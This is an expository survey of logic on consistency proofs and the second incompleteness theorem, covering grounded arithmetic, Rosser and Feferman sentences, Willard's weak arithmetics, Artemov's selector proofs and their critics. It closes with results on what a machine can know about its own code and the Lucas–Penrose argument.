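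### Grounded arithmetic

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at EPFL in Lausanne, has built several systems that drop the requirement. Ford (2024), in *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction*, allows any recursive definition, including one that defines L as ¬L. In classical logic this definition leads to a contradiction in four steps:

1. Assume L.
2. By the definition, ¬L.
3. The assumption led to a contradiction, so ¬L holds without it.
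4. By the definition, L holds as well.

Ford adds a premise to some of the inference rules, much as some programming languages check a value's type while a program runs. Here, the third step requires a proof that L is either true or false. Evaluating L requires evaluating ¬L, which requires evaluating L again. The computation never returns a value, so the premise is unavailable and the derivation stops. In *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, Srikanth and Ford (2026) used a proof assistant to prove that the Liar and two other self-referential sentences are computations that never end.

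Logicians call a system like this paracomplete, meaning that it can reject both a sentence and its negation without contradiction. Ford's *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic* (2026), a talk at the Saul Kripke Center, presented the approach as a practical version of Kripke's theory. The usual laws still hold where computations finish. In Ford's *Fact and Fiction in Grounded Set Theory* (2026), for instance, the sets whose membership a computation settles obey the ordinary laws of union, intersection and complement.

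Ford's *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026) extends the method to statements about all numbers. In this system, RGA, "for every x, F(x)" is true if the system's own proof search finds a proof of F(x) that works for an arbitrary x. It is false if the system refutes F(n) for some n. If neither happens, the statement is ungrounded and has no truth value. RGA proves that addition and multiplication always give a result, and it can represent every computably enumerable set. Ford has proved in Isabelle that RGA is consistent and that it proves exactly the well-formed sentences that are true under these definitions.

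That last result is a kind of completeness, and Ford uses it to dispute the popular summary of Gödel's theorem, that no consistent system with arithmetic is complete. The summary leaves out the assumption of classical logic. But RGA is still incomplete in that it neither proves nor refutes some sentences. The argument about the program m applies to RGA, because it requires only a consistent system whose theorems a program can list and which correctly proves the results of finite computations. So no program can list the sentences that RGA leaves undecided either.

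Many of these sentences are familiar. If a program p never halts, RGA can prove for each particular n that p has not halted after n steps. If RGA could also always prove the general statement "for every n, p has not halted after n steps", a program could list all the programs that never halt, which is impossible. So for some p, the general statement is ungrounded even though RGA can prove every instance of it. In ordinary arithmetic that statement is true. RGA avoids unprovable truths of this kind by not counting such statements as true.

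The system gains a truth predicate. A consistent classical T cannot have one that satisfies "φ is true if and only if φ" for every φ. Ford (2026), in *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, defines truth for the whole language of RGA inside RGA, and shows that whenever RGA proves a formula, it can also derive that the formula is true. The consistency of RGA follows from these results. Ford checked the work in Isabelle/HOL, whose higher-order logic is classical and considerably stronger than PA, so the work gives someone who doubts PA no independent reason to trust RGA.

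Another of his systems, OGA, differs in one rule. If every instance of a general statement has a definite answer, the rule allows the inference that the general statement has one too, even if nobody can find it. Ford (2026), in *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic*, shows that the Gödel sentence then has a value again but neither a proof nor a refutation, and calls it a "genuine fiction". This is the closest of his proposals to an official value "unprovable". Ford also proves that OGA stays consistent when any finite number of true fictions are added as axioms. But whoever adds them has to choose true ones, and no program can list those, because OGA's theorems are computably enumerable and its truths are not.

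Ford returned to Gödel in November 2026 with *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic*. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov reports that Ford adds an inference rule, adoption-RGA, to derive a single consistency sentence about all numbers, and that this rule turns RGA into a strictly stronger system, RGA⁺. Artemov compares it with a rule that Joseph Shoenfield studied in 1959. Shoenfield's rule lets one conclude "for every x, F(x)" if some program produces a proof of F(n) for each number n. Adding it to PA yields Con(PA), because a program can produce, for each n, a PA-proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. If the comparison is right, the consistency sentence in Ford's system comes from the added rule, much as PA + Con(PA) gets Con(PA) from an added axiom.

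Artemov's brief description does not specify whether the sentence expresses the consistency of RGA or of RGA⁺. If it expresses the consistency of RGA, a stronger system proves the consistency of a weaker one, as in the sequence of increasingly strong theories above PA. If it expresses the consistency of RGA⁺, the system proves its own consistency, which no consistent classical theory with enough arithmetic can do. RGA⁺ could still be consistent in that case. The classical proof of the second theorem relies on implications that start from "G has a proof", which means that a certain search succeeds. If the search runs forever, grounded arithmetic may give "G has a proof" no truth value, and then the usual rule for proving an implication does not apply.

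A reader who adds the arithmetical theorems of RGA⁺ to PA and reasons classically from them is using a different formal system. If that system is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

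## Systems that prove their own consistency

The second incompleteness theorem applies to a particular sentence, Con(T), in theories with enough arithmetic to satisfy the derivability conditions. Logicians have obtained consistency proofs inside a system by changing the sentence or weakening the arithmetic. Artemov changes neither. He proves separately for each derivation that it contains no contradiction, instead of proving one general sentence.

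### Rosser's consistency sentence

Rosser strengthened the first theorem by comparing the codes of two proofs, and the same comparison defines another notion of proof. A number is a Rosser proof of φ in T if it codes a T-proof of φ and no smaller number codes a T-proof of ¬φ. T is Rosser consistent if no number is a Rosser proof of 0 = 1.

If T is consistent, even Robinson arithmetic proves that T is Rosser consistent. T proves 0 ≠ 1, so let k be the code of such a proof. No number above k is a Rosser proof of 0 = 1, because k is smaller and codes a refutation. A finite computation shows that no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1.

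The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out on a mailing list that the computation also succeeds for some inconsistent theories. It succeeds whenever the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before the first proof of 0 = 1. Artemov (2019) quotes and answers Heck's message in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*.

Let Prov^R(φ) be the sentence "φ has a Rosser proof in T". If T is consistent, the sentences with Rosser proofs are exactly the theorems of T, and D1 holds. But T proves ¬Prov^R(0 = 1), which the proof of the second theorem shows would be impossible if D2 and D3 also held, so at least one of them fails. Toshiyasu Arai showed in 1990 that some orderings of the proofs preserve D2 and others preserve D3.

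*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a cruder example that makes the failure easier to see. Let Prov*(φ) mean that T proves φ and φ is not the sentence 0 = 1. T trivially proves ¬Prov*(0 = 1). T also proves 0 = 2 → 0 = 1, so if D2 held, T would prove that Prov*(0 = 2) implies Prov*(0 = 1). T would then prove that 0 = 2 has no proof in T, which implies Con(T). So D2 fails if T is consistent.

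A program could use Rosser's rule and accept a theorem of T only after checking that no earlier proof refutes it. PA can prove that this program never accepts both a sentence and its negation. But if T is inconsistent, the program accepts whichever of the two has the earlier proof, and the order of the proofs doesn't indicate which is true. T also cannot prove that the program accepts every theorem of T, because T proves that the program never accepts 0 = 1, and together these would imply Con(T).

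### Feferman's description of the axioms

In 1960 Feferman kept the ordinary notion of proof and changed the description of PA's axioms. Let PA_n be the theory whose axioms are the first n axioms of PA. Andrzej Mostowski had shown in 1952 that PA proves Con(PA_n) for each particular n. Feferman's description adds a condition to each axiom:

x is the nth axiom of PA, and PA_n is consistent.

Call the theory with these axioms PA*. If PA is consistent, every axiom of PA meets the condition, so PA* and PA have the same axioms. But PA proves Con(PA*), by the following argument. Suppose a derivation of 0 = 1 uses only axioms of PA*, and let the nth axiom of PA be the last one on the list that it uses. Then PA_n is inconsistent. But the nth axiom belongs to PA* only if PA_n is consistent, so there is no such derivation.

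D3 fails here. D1 holds because, for each actual axiom, PA proves that the axiom meets the condition (Mostowski's theorem). D2 holds because joining two proofs still gives a proof. The usual argument for D3 requires that a finite check can confirm any proof, but no finite check can confirm that PA_n is consistent.

The test for axioms in a program's source code always finishes, so a program that reads its own code will not find Feferman's description there. Feferman's test would have to complete an endless search for a contradiction before admitting an axiom. In the same paper, Feferman proved that the second theorem holds for every description of the axioms that amounts to a program listing them.

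Con(PA*) is also true whether or not PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, PA* would contain only the axioms before the first contradiction, so it would still be consistent. Doubting PA's consistency therefore amounts to doubting that PA* contains all of PA's axioms, since PA proves that this is equivalent to Con(PA).

Some philosophers have nevertheless used such sentences against the usual reading of the second theorem. In *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, Chow (2019) recalls that Detlefsen's defence of Hilbert's programme relied heavily on Rosser's predicates, but Chow was not convinced that Detlefsen had found anything wrong with Con(PA). Grobner thinks the main question is whether the derivability conditions are part of the notion of formal provability or just one convenient way to formalise it. For a reasoning program, at least D2 is hard to give up, because it is the condition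 that the program can combine two results to get a third.

### Arithmetic in which products may not exist

Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, began publishing in 1993 on systems that are too weak for the second theorem to apply to them but can still describe their own proofs. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the numbers they start from. A formula can use division to express "x times y is z", and the systems prove particular facts such as 6 × 7 = 42, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product.

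Each of Willard's systems has an axiom stating that the system itself is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA gave the inconsistent system S, but Willard proved, in ordinary arithmetic, that his weaker systems stay consistent.

The usual proof of the second theorem needs long texts to exist, so it fails in a system that cannot prove that products always exist. When texts are coded as numbers, joining a text with code x to one with code y gives a code at least as large as x times y. Such a system therefore cannot prove that two proofs can always be joined, which D2 requires. Repeated multiplication also produces large numbers much faster than repeated addition. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits.

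Some versions prove that every two numbers have a sum, but their consistency axiom covers only a restricted kind of proof, the semantic tableau, which breaks a sentence into its parts and never uses a lemma. PA proves that a theory is consistent for tableaux exactly when it is consistent for ordinary proofs. Weak systems cannot prove this, because removing the lemmas can make a proof enormously longer. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* notes that these notions of consistency behave differently over different base theories. Robert Solovay, extending work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves that every number has a successor. Willard's systems whose consistency axiom covers ordinary proofs therefore do not prove that every number has a successor.

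The systems can still prove much about particular numbers and general laws. Willard can add all of PA's Π1 theorems, such as "x times y equals y times x whenever both exist", as axioms. But the systems lose the ability to show that large objects exist. For example, a programmer would take for granted that a program which takes x times y steps on inputs x and y always halts, but such a system cannot prove this, because a record of the run would be larger than the product.

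### A set theory with a finite model for every proof

Willard's systems prove their consistency from an axiom that asserts it. In 2019 Fedor Pakhomov published a set theory, H_<ω, that proves its own consistency without such an axiom, where consistency covers ordinary proofs. The theory concerns the hereditarily finite sets, which one can build from the empty set in finitely many steps. Infinitely many axioms, one for each level, guarantee that each of these sets exists.

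Any finite number of these axioms hold in some finite collection of sets. The natural numbers are among the sets, so such a collection has a largest number. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, Pakhomov's theory cannot prove that every number has a successor, although it can prove that each particular number, such as 1,000, exists. It thereby avoids Pudlák's strong form of the second theorem, which applies to every consistent theory in which one can interpret Robinson arithmetic.

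The consistency sentence of Pakhomov's theory expresses the theory's consistency only given our assumption that there is no largest number. The theory itself does not rule one out. If there were a largest number, the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1" would not cover proofs too long to have a code.

### Proving consistency one derivation at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps PA and its standard proof predicate in an argument that first appeared in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Moshe Vardi gave him a simple example in 2021, using the theory F_ω from the staircase above PA. Given a derivation D in F_ω, we can find an n such that D uses only axioms of F_n. Con(F_n) is an axiom of F_ω, and it implies that D does not end in 0 = 1. Vardi asked what is wrong with this as a proof in F_ω that F_ω is consistent.

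Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, answers that nothing is wrong with the argument. It does not derive the sentence Con(F_ω), so the second theorem does not rule it out. Artemov calls it a selector proof, which consists of a program s, the selector, that produces a T-proof of each sentence in an infinite series, and a T-proof that s always succeeds. For consistency, the nth sentence in the series is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

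PA has no axioms Con(F_n) to cite, so its selector has more to do:

1. Given a derivation D, compute a number n that bounds the complexity of its formulas, measured by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate.
2. Write down a truth definition Tr_n for sentences up to that complexity. By Tarski's theorem no formula defines truth for all of arithmetic, but there is one for each level. Sentences without unbounded quantifiers have truth values that a program can compute, and each further level needs one more quantifier in the definition.
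3. Prove in PA that the axioms used in D satisfy Tr_n and that the rules of inference preserve it. By induction on the length of D, every line of D satisfies Tr_n.
4. Prove in PA that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr_n. So 0 = 1 is not a line of D.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a recipe that a program s can follow. Prove in PA that for every x, s(x) is a PA-proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

The recipe is mathematically sound. Artemov's critics dispute only whether PA's proof of the sentence in step 5 amounts to a proof of consistency.

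Artemov's best argument comes from ordinary practice. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every number. PA's language has no variables for properties, so no single sentence of PA expresses this principle. Textbooks show how to turn any formula into a proof of complete induction for that formula, so people say that PA proves complete induction. Artemov also points out that Hilbert described a consistency proof as an operation on derivations, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds.

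Grobner extends the method to ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). Given a derivation, the selector extracts the finitely many axioms the derivation uses and produces a ZF-proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner sees this as a form of uniformity that falls between proving each instance separately and proving Con(ZF), and does not present it as a challenge to Gödel's theorem.

### A test that inconsistent theories pass

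Aleksandar Ignjatović was the first to note exactly which theories' consistency a selector can prove, according to Gadsby, who derives the answer from a more general result. T selector-proves the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). (If one verifies the selector in a weaker, sound theory contained in T, that theory has to prove the implication.)

Suppose Con(T) → Con(W) has a proof, and take any number x. If x does not code a W-proof of 0 = 1, T proves this by computation. If x does code one, then W is inconsistent, so T is inconsistent too and proves everything, including the false statement that x does not code one. In both cases, T proves that x does not code a W-proof of 0 = 1. Conversely, suppose that for each number x, T proves this. If some x did code a W-proof of 0 = 1, T would prove that as well, by computation, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent,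 W is too.

When W is T itself, the condition is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is a logical truth and holds whatever T's axioms are. So even PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency, selector-proves its own consistency.

The formal part of the argument works even for an inconsistent theory. Heck's example is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. A weak fragment of PA proves that, for every n, this theory proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. In the same exchange, Artemov objected that Heck had analysed a technical notion that the 2019 preprint discusses but rejects, and that the real proposal was different. In a further message with the same title, Heck replied that Artemov's proof is an informal version of the same claim and is straightforward to formalise as such.

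Artemov's later papers make this distinction more explicit. The 2024 paper describes a fake selector that first checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does, the selector derives "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" from the contradiction. Otherwise, it verifies the same statement by computation. PA proves that this program always succeeds. Artemov accepts that the selector proves every sentence in the series but denies that it proves consistency, because its output gives no reason why x is free of contradiction.

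On this view a consistency proof has an informal part, which must be a sound mathematical argument, and a formal part, which only checks that the argument uses nothing beyond the axioms of PA. Artemov argues that the usual reading of the second theorem also needs informal judgement, because PA proves Rosser's consistency sentence and one has to judge that this sentence does not express consistency.

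The comparison is fair up to a point. But rejecting Rosser's sentence only requires understanding what it means, whereas accepting a selector proof requires deciding whether its axioms are true, and the form of the proof doesn't help with that. For example, the axiom 0 = 1 is by itself a one-line derivation in PA + 0 = 1. Grobner's selector extracts that axiom and cites a proof in PA + 0 = 1 that the axiom is consistent. Such a proof exists because the theory proves everything. The selector follows the prescribed steps, without the shortcut in Artemov's fake selector, but its conclusion is false.

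We reject this proof because we know that 0 = 1 is false, and we accept the proof for PA because we believe PA's axioms, including induction for formulas of every complexity. Anyone who believes these axioms already has a reason to believe Con(PA), since valid rules never lead from true axioms to a false conclusion. Someone who doubts induction for complicated formulas has no reason to trust the proofs that s produces, because those proofs use such induction.

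Artemov accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how far we trust T, and calls T a "trusted core" that need not grow. Unlike the simple argument from truth, the selector proof never uses a truth definition for the whole of arithmetic, so each of its outputs stays within PA. This is an advantage, but it does not reduce how much of PA we have to trust.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) observes that every consistency proof rests on assumptions, and that a sceptic can always ask for a proof of those. But the assumptions can differ in kind. In 1936, for example, Gerhard Gentzen proved Con(PA) in a theory that is neither weaker nor stronger than PA, using only very weak arithmetic plus induction along one particular well-order. A person can examine that extra principle directly, and might accept it while still doubting some of PA's induction axioms.

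### Whether Con(PA) says more than consistency

Artemov also holds that Con(PA), the sentence that Gödel's theorem shows to be unprovable in PA, is the wrong way to express consistency. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) compares Con(PA) with the series of sentences "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and so on. PA already proves every sentence in the series, so adding them all does not strengthen it, but adding Con(PA) does. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency as Hilbert meant it, which concerns only derivations that someone could write down. In a nonstandard model, Con(PA) can fail because of a nonstandard number that corresponds to no derivation. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* accepts this reasoning and says that Artemov's work partly vindicates Hilbert's programme.

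But we could say the same about any Π1 sentence. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves that 4 is the sum of two primes, that 6 is, and so on for every even number, and adding all these theorems to PA changes nothing. By Artemov's reasoning, the sentence "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" would be stronger than Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians do not draw that conclusion, because they read "every number" as referring to the natural numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly when no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. Artemov agrees that the series and the sentence are equivalent for the natural numbers, but holds that provability in PA requires us to consider all of PA's models.

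PA needs infinitely many sentences to express complete induction because it has no variables for properties. But it can express consistency in one sentence, because it has variables for numbers and numbers can code derivations.

Artemov tries to prove in PA that the series is equivalent to consistency. This requires a sentence of PA for "every member of the series is true", which Artemov writes using a truth definition for simple sentences. PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), so the series is no weaker than Con(PA) when it is stated as a single sentence.

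A selector proof does provide more than a separate proof of each instance, because PA must also prove that the selector always works. Heck concedes this, using the theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes as an example. Because the theorem is true, PA proves each instance, but the theorem's truth alone does not guarantee that PA proves that it proves every instance.

Gadsby's more general result, which also covers such cases, is that the instances of a Π1 sentence have a selector proof in PA exactly when PA + Con(PA) proves the sentence itself. So a reasoner who treated selector proofs as proofs of Π1 sentences would be using Con(PA) as an extra axiom. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA because Artemov does not allow the step from a selector proof to the general sentence.

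In 2019, Chow was not persuaded that Artemov's argument offered any new philosophical insight. Logicians had long known that for each finite set of ZF's axioms, ZF proves that the set has a model, and that similar results hold for PA. The comparison with Mostowski's theorem supports Chow's view of the mathematical core of the argument. Artemov adds the claim that a program that produces those proofs, together with its verification, should be called a consistency proof.

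### Compact and non-compact proofs

Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov in 2019 which consistency proofs the second theorem rules out. Artemov answers in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) with a distinction based on an observation by Gadsby. A selector proof in PA is compact if PA proves that all the proofs the selector produces use only axioms from one fixed finite part W of PA. Otherwise it is non-compact.

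A series F(0), F(1), F(2), ... has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves the general sentence "for every n, F(n)". In one direction, PA proves uniform reflection for any finite set W of its axioms, since a single partial truth definition is enough for the axioms in W. So if PA proves that W proves F(n) for every n, PA also proves that F(n) holds for every n. In the other direction, an ordinary proof of the general sentence uses only finitely many axioms, and each instance follows from those. The second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out any compact selector proof of PA's consistency.

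Artemov's proof is non-compact because no finite part of PA supplies all the induction that step 3 needs. The truth definition Tr_n becomes more complicated as the formulas in D do, so step 3 needs induction for ever more complicated formulas.

The individual facts do not need ever stronger axioms. If PA is consistent, Robinson arithmetic can prove by computation that any given number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The fake selector finds exactly these proofs. But PA cannot prove that the computation always gives this result, because such a proof would make the selector proof compact and yield Con(PA).

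### Where selector proofs stop

Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA cannot selector-prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA). By Ignjatović's criterion, such a proof would require PA to prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

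Using one selector to prove things about another selector's proofs does not make any new statements provable. Suppose PA proves that, for every x, s(x) is a proof that r(x) is a proof of F(x). Gadsby shows that F(x) then already has an ordinary selector proof, because PA can prove that explicit reflection removes the extra layer.

PA can still selector-prove the consistency of some theories stronger than itself. One of them adds a weakened consistency sentence called slow consistency. Let f be a particular function that grows too fast for PA to prove that f(n) has a value for every n. Slow consistency states that whenever f(n) has a value, PA with induction restricted to formulas of complexity n is consistent. Since f(n) does have a value for every n, the sentence is true exactly when Con(PA) is, but PA cannot prove that they are equivalent. Anton Freund and Pakhomov used a selector to show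 that if PA is consistent, it stays consistent when a principle of this kind is added. Gadsby suggests that selector proofs could be useful for results like this, which compare the consistency of two theories. He takes no side on whether PA has proved its own consistency.

### The claim about self-verifying AI

In 2026 Artemov extended the argument to artificial intelligence. He writes that refuting the unprovability of consistency removes a "perceived logical barrier" to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, and undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument about minds and machines. In *Two Models of Consistency*, a talk in Bern, Artemov (2026) says that a system can be consistent and "self-aware of that consistency". He says that trusting a theory's consistency used to mean trusting infinitely many derivations, but now only requires checking a single certificate, by hand or with an independent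 proof checker.

The checker would confirm that for every x, s(x) is a PA-proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. To conclude that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, we must also trust all of the infinitely many proofs s(x). The checker would accept a certificate of the same form for the inconsistent theory PA + 0 = 1. To tell the two theories apart, someone has to judge whether their axioms are true, as Artemov's own account of the informal part requires.

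If PA proves that a program never enters some bad state, we still need PA to be consistent to conclude that the program is safe. Artemov also suggests in the 2024 paper that PA's proof of its own consistency meets this requirement. It does not, because an inconsistent PA would prove both that the program is safe and that the selector succeeds.

A program does not need a selector proof for a derivation it has already produced, because it can check whether the last line is 0 = 1. A general guarantee is more useful for derivations it has not produced yet, but the selector does not give PA such a guarantee.

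## What a machine can know about its own code

People who accept PA usually also believe that whatever PA proves is true, and PA cannot prove that about itself. To find out whether a program could believe that its own results are true, logicians treat the sentences it prints as its knowledge. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2018) imagines asking a machine to list what it knows in the language of PA extended by an operator K, read as "I know that". The list might contain 1 + 1 = 2, then K(1 + 1 = 2), and so on. The machine need not be conscious or intelligent, since the mathematics concerns only the computably enumerable set of sentences it prints.

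A machine is factive if everything it knows is true. This includes a machine that prints nothing but excludes one that prints every sentence. A machine that prints exactly the consequences of PA is also factive, but it does not know this, because PA has no axioms about K.

The agents studied here satisfy the following conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

- The agent knows every truth of logic and every axiom of PA.
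- If it knows φ → ψ and φ, it knows ψ: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ: Kφ → KKφ.
- It knows that the conditions above hold.
- It is factive: Kφ → φ.

The agent does not have to know that the last condition holds. The first condition is a strong idealisation, since most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, as Koellner (2018) points out in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. But the contradiction derived below needs only a few short deductions, so it does not depend on the idealisation.

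K applies to a sentence directly, whereas Prov_T is an arithmetical formula about the sentence's code number. The diagonal lemma works only for formulas about codes. A consistent theory that describes its own provability by such a formula cannot prove its own reflection principle. In *Proving Unprovability*, Whittle (2017) compares this limit to the Liar paradox. When K is an operator, PA does not provide a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", so an agent can know that its knowledge is factive without contradiction. This changes once the agent has its own code, because the code is an arithmetical description of K.

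### An agent that knows both is inconsistent

Let e be the code of a program. An agent knows that its code is e if it knows, for every sentence φ,

Kφ ↔ program e prints φ.

It knows that it is factive if it knows Kφ → φ for every φ. William Reinhardt proved in the mid-1980s that no agent of this kind can know both, and Alexander gives a short proof. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "program e never prints D". The agent therefore knows three things:

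1. D ↔ program e never prints D (from PA).
2. KD ↔ program e prints D (from its code).
3. KD → D (from its factivity).

Suppose D is false. Then program e prints D by line 1, so the agent knows D by line 2, and D is true by line 3, which contradicts the assumption. So D is true. This argument uses only logic and the three lines, all of which the agent knows, so the agent knows D. But then program e prints D by line 2, so D is false by line 1, which contradicts the conclusion that D is true.

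From the first part of this argument, we can conclude that if the agent is factive and its code is e, then D is true and the agent does not know it. The contradiction arises only when the agent also knows line 3 and can draw the same conclusion.

In everyday speech, "whatever I know is true" is trivial, because nobody calls a false belief knowledge. For an agent that knows its code, it means that a particular program never prints a false sentence, which is a substantial mathematical claim and implies that the program is consistent. Löb's theorem applies to such an agent, with K ("I know that") in the role of provability, so the agent knows Kφ → φ only for sentences φ that it already knows. A consistent agent therefore does not know "if I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".

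The trouble arises even if some of the agent's beliefs are false. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012) cites a 1980 result of Richmond Thomason about agents whose beliefs are described by a formula about the codes of sentences. If such an agent believes that all its beliefs are true, it believes everything, just as a theory that proves its own reflection principle proves every sentence.

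### Knowing the code

An agent can know its exact code if it gives up knowing that it is factive. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs one with Kleene's recursion theorem. Slightly simplified, the construction is as follows:

1. For each number n, let A(n) be a list of axioms. It contains the axioms of PA, the conditions above on logic, modus ponens and introspection, and the sentences "Kφ ↔ program n prints φ". For every axiom on the list, the same axiom with K in front is also on the list. The sentences Kφ → φ are left out.
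2. Given n, we can write a program that prints every consequence of A(n).
3. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n itself prints exactly the consequences of A(n). Fix this n.
4. Interpret Kφ as "φ follows from A(n)". All the axioms are then true of the natural numbers. For example, "Kφ ↔ program n prints φ" is true because of the choice of n, and an axiom with K in front is true because the sentence after the K is itself an axiom.
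5. True axioms have only true consequences, so everything the machine knows is true.

The last step shows that Kφ → φ holds for every φ, although this is not an axiom. The machine cannot know this, because it would then be inconsistent. It can still use its knowledge of its code, for example to work out a program that lists exactly those Turing machines it knows run forever.

Alexander considers the main objection to be that an agent that doesn't know its knowledge is true hardly has the concept of knowledge. He answers with Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective mathematics. A mathematician might be convinced on empirical grounds that mathematics is sound, while doubting that this has a mathematical proof. Alexander adds that a truthful machine that knows its code could be useful in practice, and that calling it a "believing machine" would wrongly suggest that it might assert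 falsehoods. That is reasonable, but we can rule out falsehoods only because we carried out step 5 from outside the machine, and a user who has only the machine's output doesn't have that proof.

### Knowing that the knowledge is true

An agent can easily know that what it knows is true if it need not know anything about its code. Its axioms are the five conditions together with PA, and Kφ means "φ follows from the axioms, and φ is true". This definition is not circular, because the truth of φ depends only on K applied to shorter sentences. Kφ → φ is true by definition and also follows from the axioms, so the agent knows it. Alexander shows that this agent knows exactly the consequences of the axioms, so a program can list its knowledge. But nothing in the construction ensures that the agent knows such a program exists.

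Reinhardt conjectured that an agent could know this as well. His strong mechanistic thesis states that the agent knows that some program lists what it knows. Compare:

- There is a program e such that the agent knows "program e lists what I know".
- The agent knows "there is a program e that lists what I know".

A machine cannot know exactly which code it has if it also knows its own factivity, meaning that it knows that everything it knows is true. Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine can still know that it has some code without knowing which, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket can know that one of the tickets will win without knowing which.

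Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. A review of his paper, *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*, describes the method as the stratification and collapsing of knowledge. Roughly, the proof divides knowledge into levels and then merges them into one. It depends on deep theorems about ordinals. Alexander explains that Carlson's task was much harder because his machines know that they are truthful. In Alexander's construction, we first check all the axioms and then conclude that their consequences are true. If factivity were among the axioms, we would need that conclusion to check them.

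The results fit together as follows:

| What a factive agent knows about its code | It knows that it is factive | It does not know that it is factive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, although it has a code | possible | possible |
| That it has some code | possible (Carlson) | possible |
| Its exact code | impossible (Reinhardt) | possible (Alexander) |

Several machines can know more about one another than any of them knows about itself. Alexander describes sequences of machines in which every machine knows the exact code of every machine, including its own, and knows that the machines below it are factive. In another arrangement, each machine knows that it is factive but knows exact codes only for the machines below it. If the machines know some basic facts about computable ordinals, these arrangements can exist only if the "below" ordering has no infinite descent. The staircase of theories above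 PA has the same restriction.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Human mathematicians seem to know both what rules they follow and that those rules are sound. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded that they cannot be machines. His *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) argues that any machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula it cannot produce as true, "but which we can see to be true". Lucas infers that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

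In *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas calls this argument "a schema of disproof" for any particular version of mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. Critics often treat it, less carefully, as an attempted proof that the mind does something no machine can do. The mechanist must first name a machine. Lucas then finds that machine's Gödel sentence, which he can see to be true. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine, the expanded machine has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas grants that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

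Hilary Putnam had already given the main objection in 1960, in response to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Suppose T is a machine that proves exactly what I can prove. I can prove that if T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true. T can prove this too, since it is the formalised first theorem, Con(T) → G. To assert G itself, I would have to prove that T is consistent, and T is likely to be very complicated. If T is consistent, it cannot prove Con(T), so I cannot prove it either.

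Careful people have been wrong about the consistency of their own mathematical reasoning. Gottlob Frege built his *Grundgesetze* on axioms he took to be laws of logic, and Bertrand Russell showed that they were contradictory. Koellner gives an example in which consistency is hard to judge even if no one has made a mistake. Let R be a Π1 sentence equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about the distribution of the primes. PA + R is consistent exactly when R is true, because PA refutes R if R is false. Anyone who could see whether this system is consistent would therefore have settled the Riemann hypothesis.

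Lucas could answer that his argument concerns what an idealised mind could see in principle. But a mind that could tell whether any given system is consistent would know the truth value of every Π1 sentence, and no program can compute all of these truth values. As Koellner says, positing such a mind therefore assumes from the start the argument's conclusion that minds are not machines.

Paul Benacerraf took the objection further in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). He pointed out that whether we can show a system's Gödel sentence to be true depends on which description of the system we have. A description such as "PA" lets us recognise the axioms and judge whether they are true. A long, unexplained program may list the same theorems without our being able to tell. A person could therefore be a machine without being able to find out which one.

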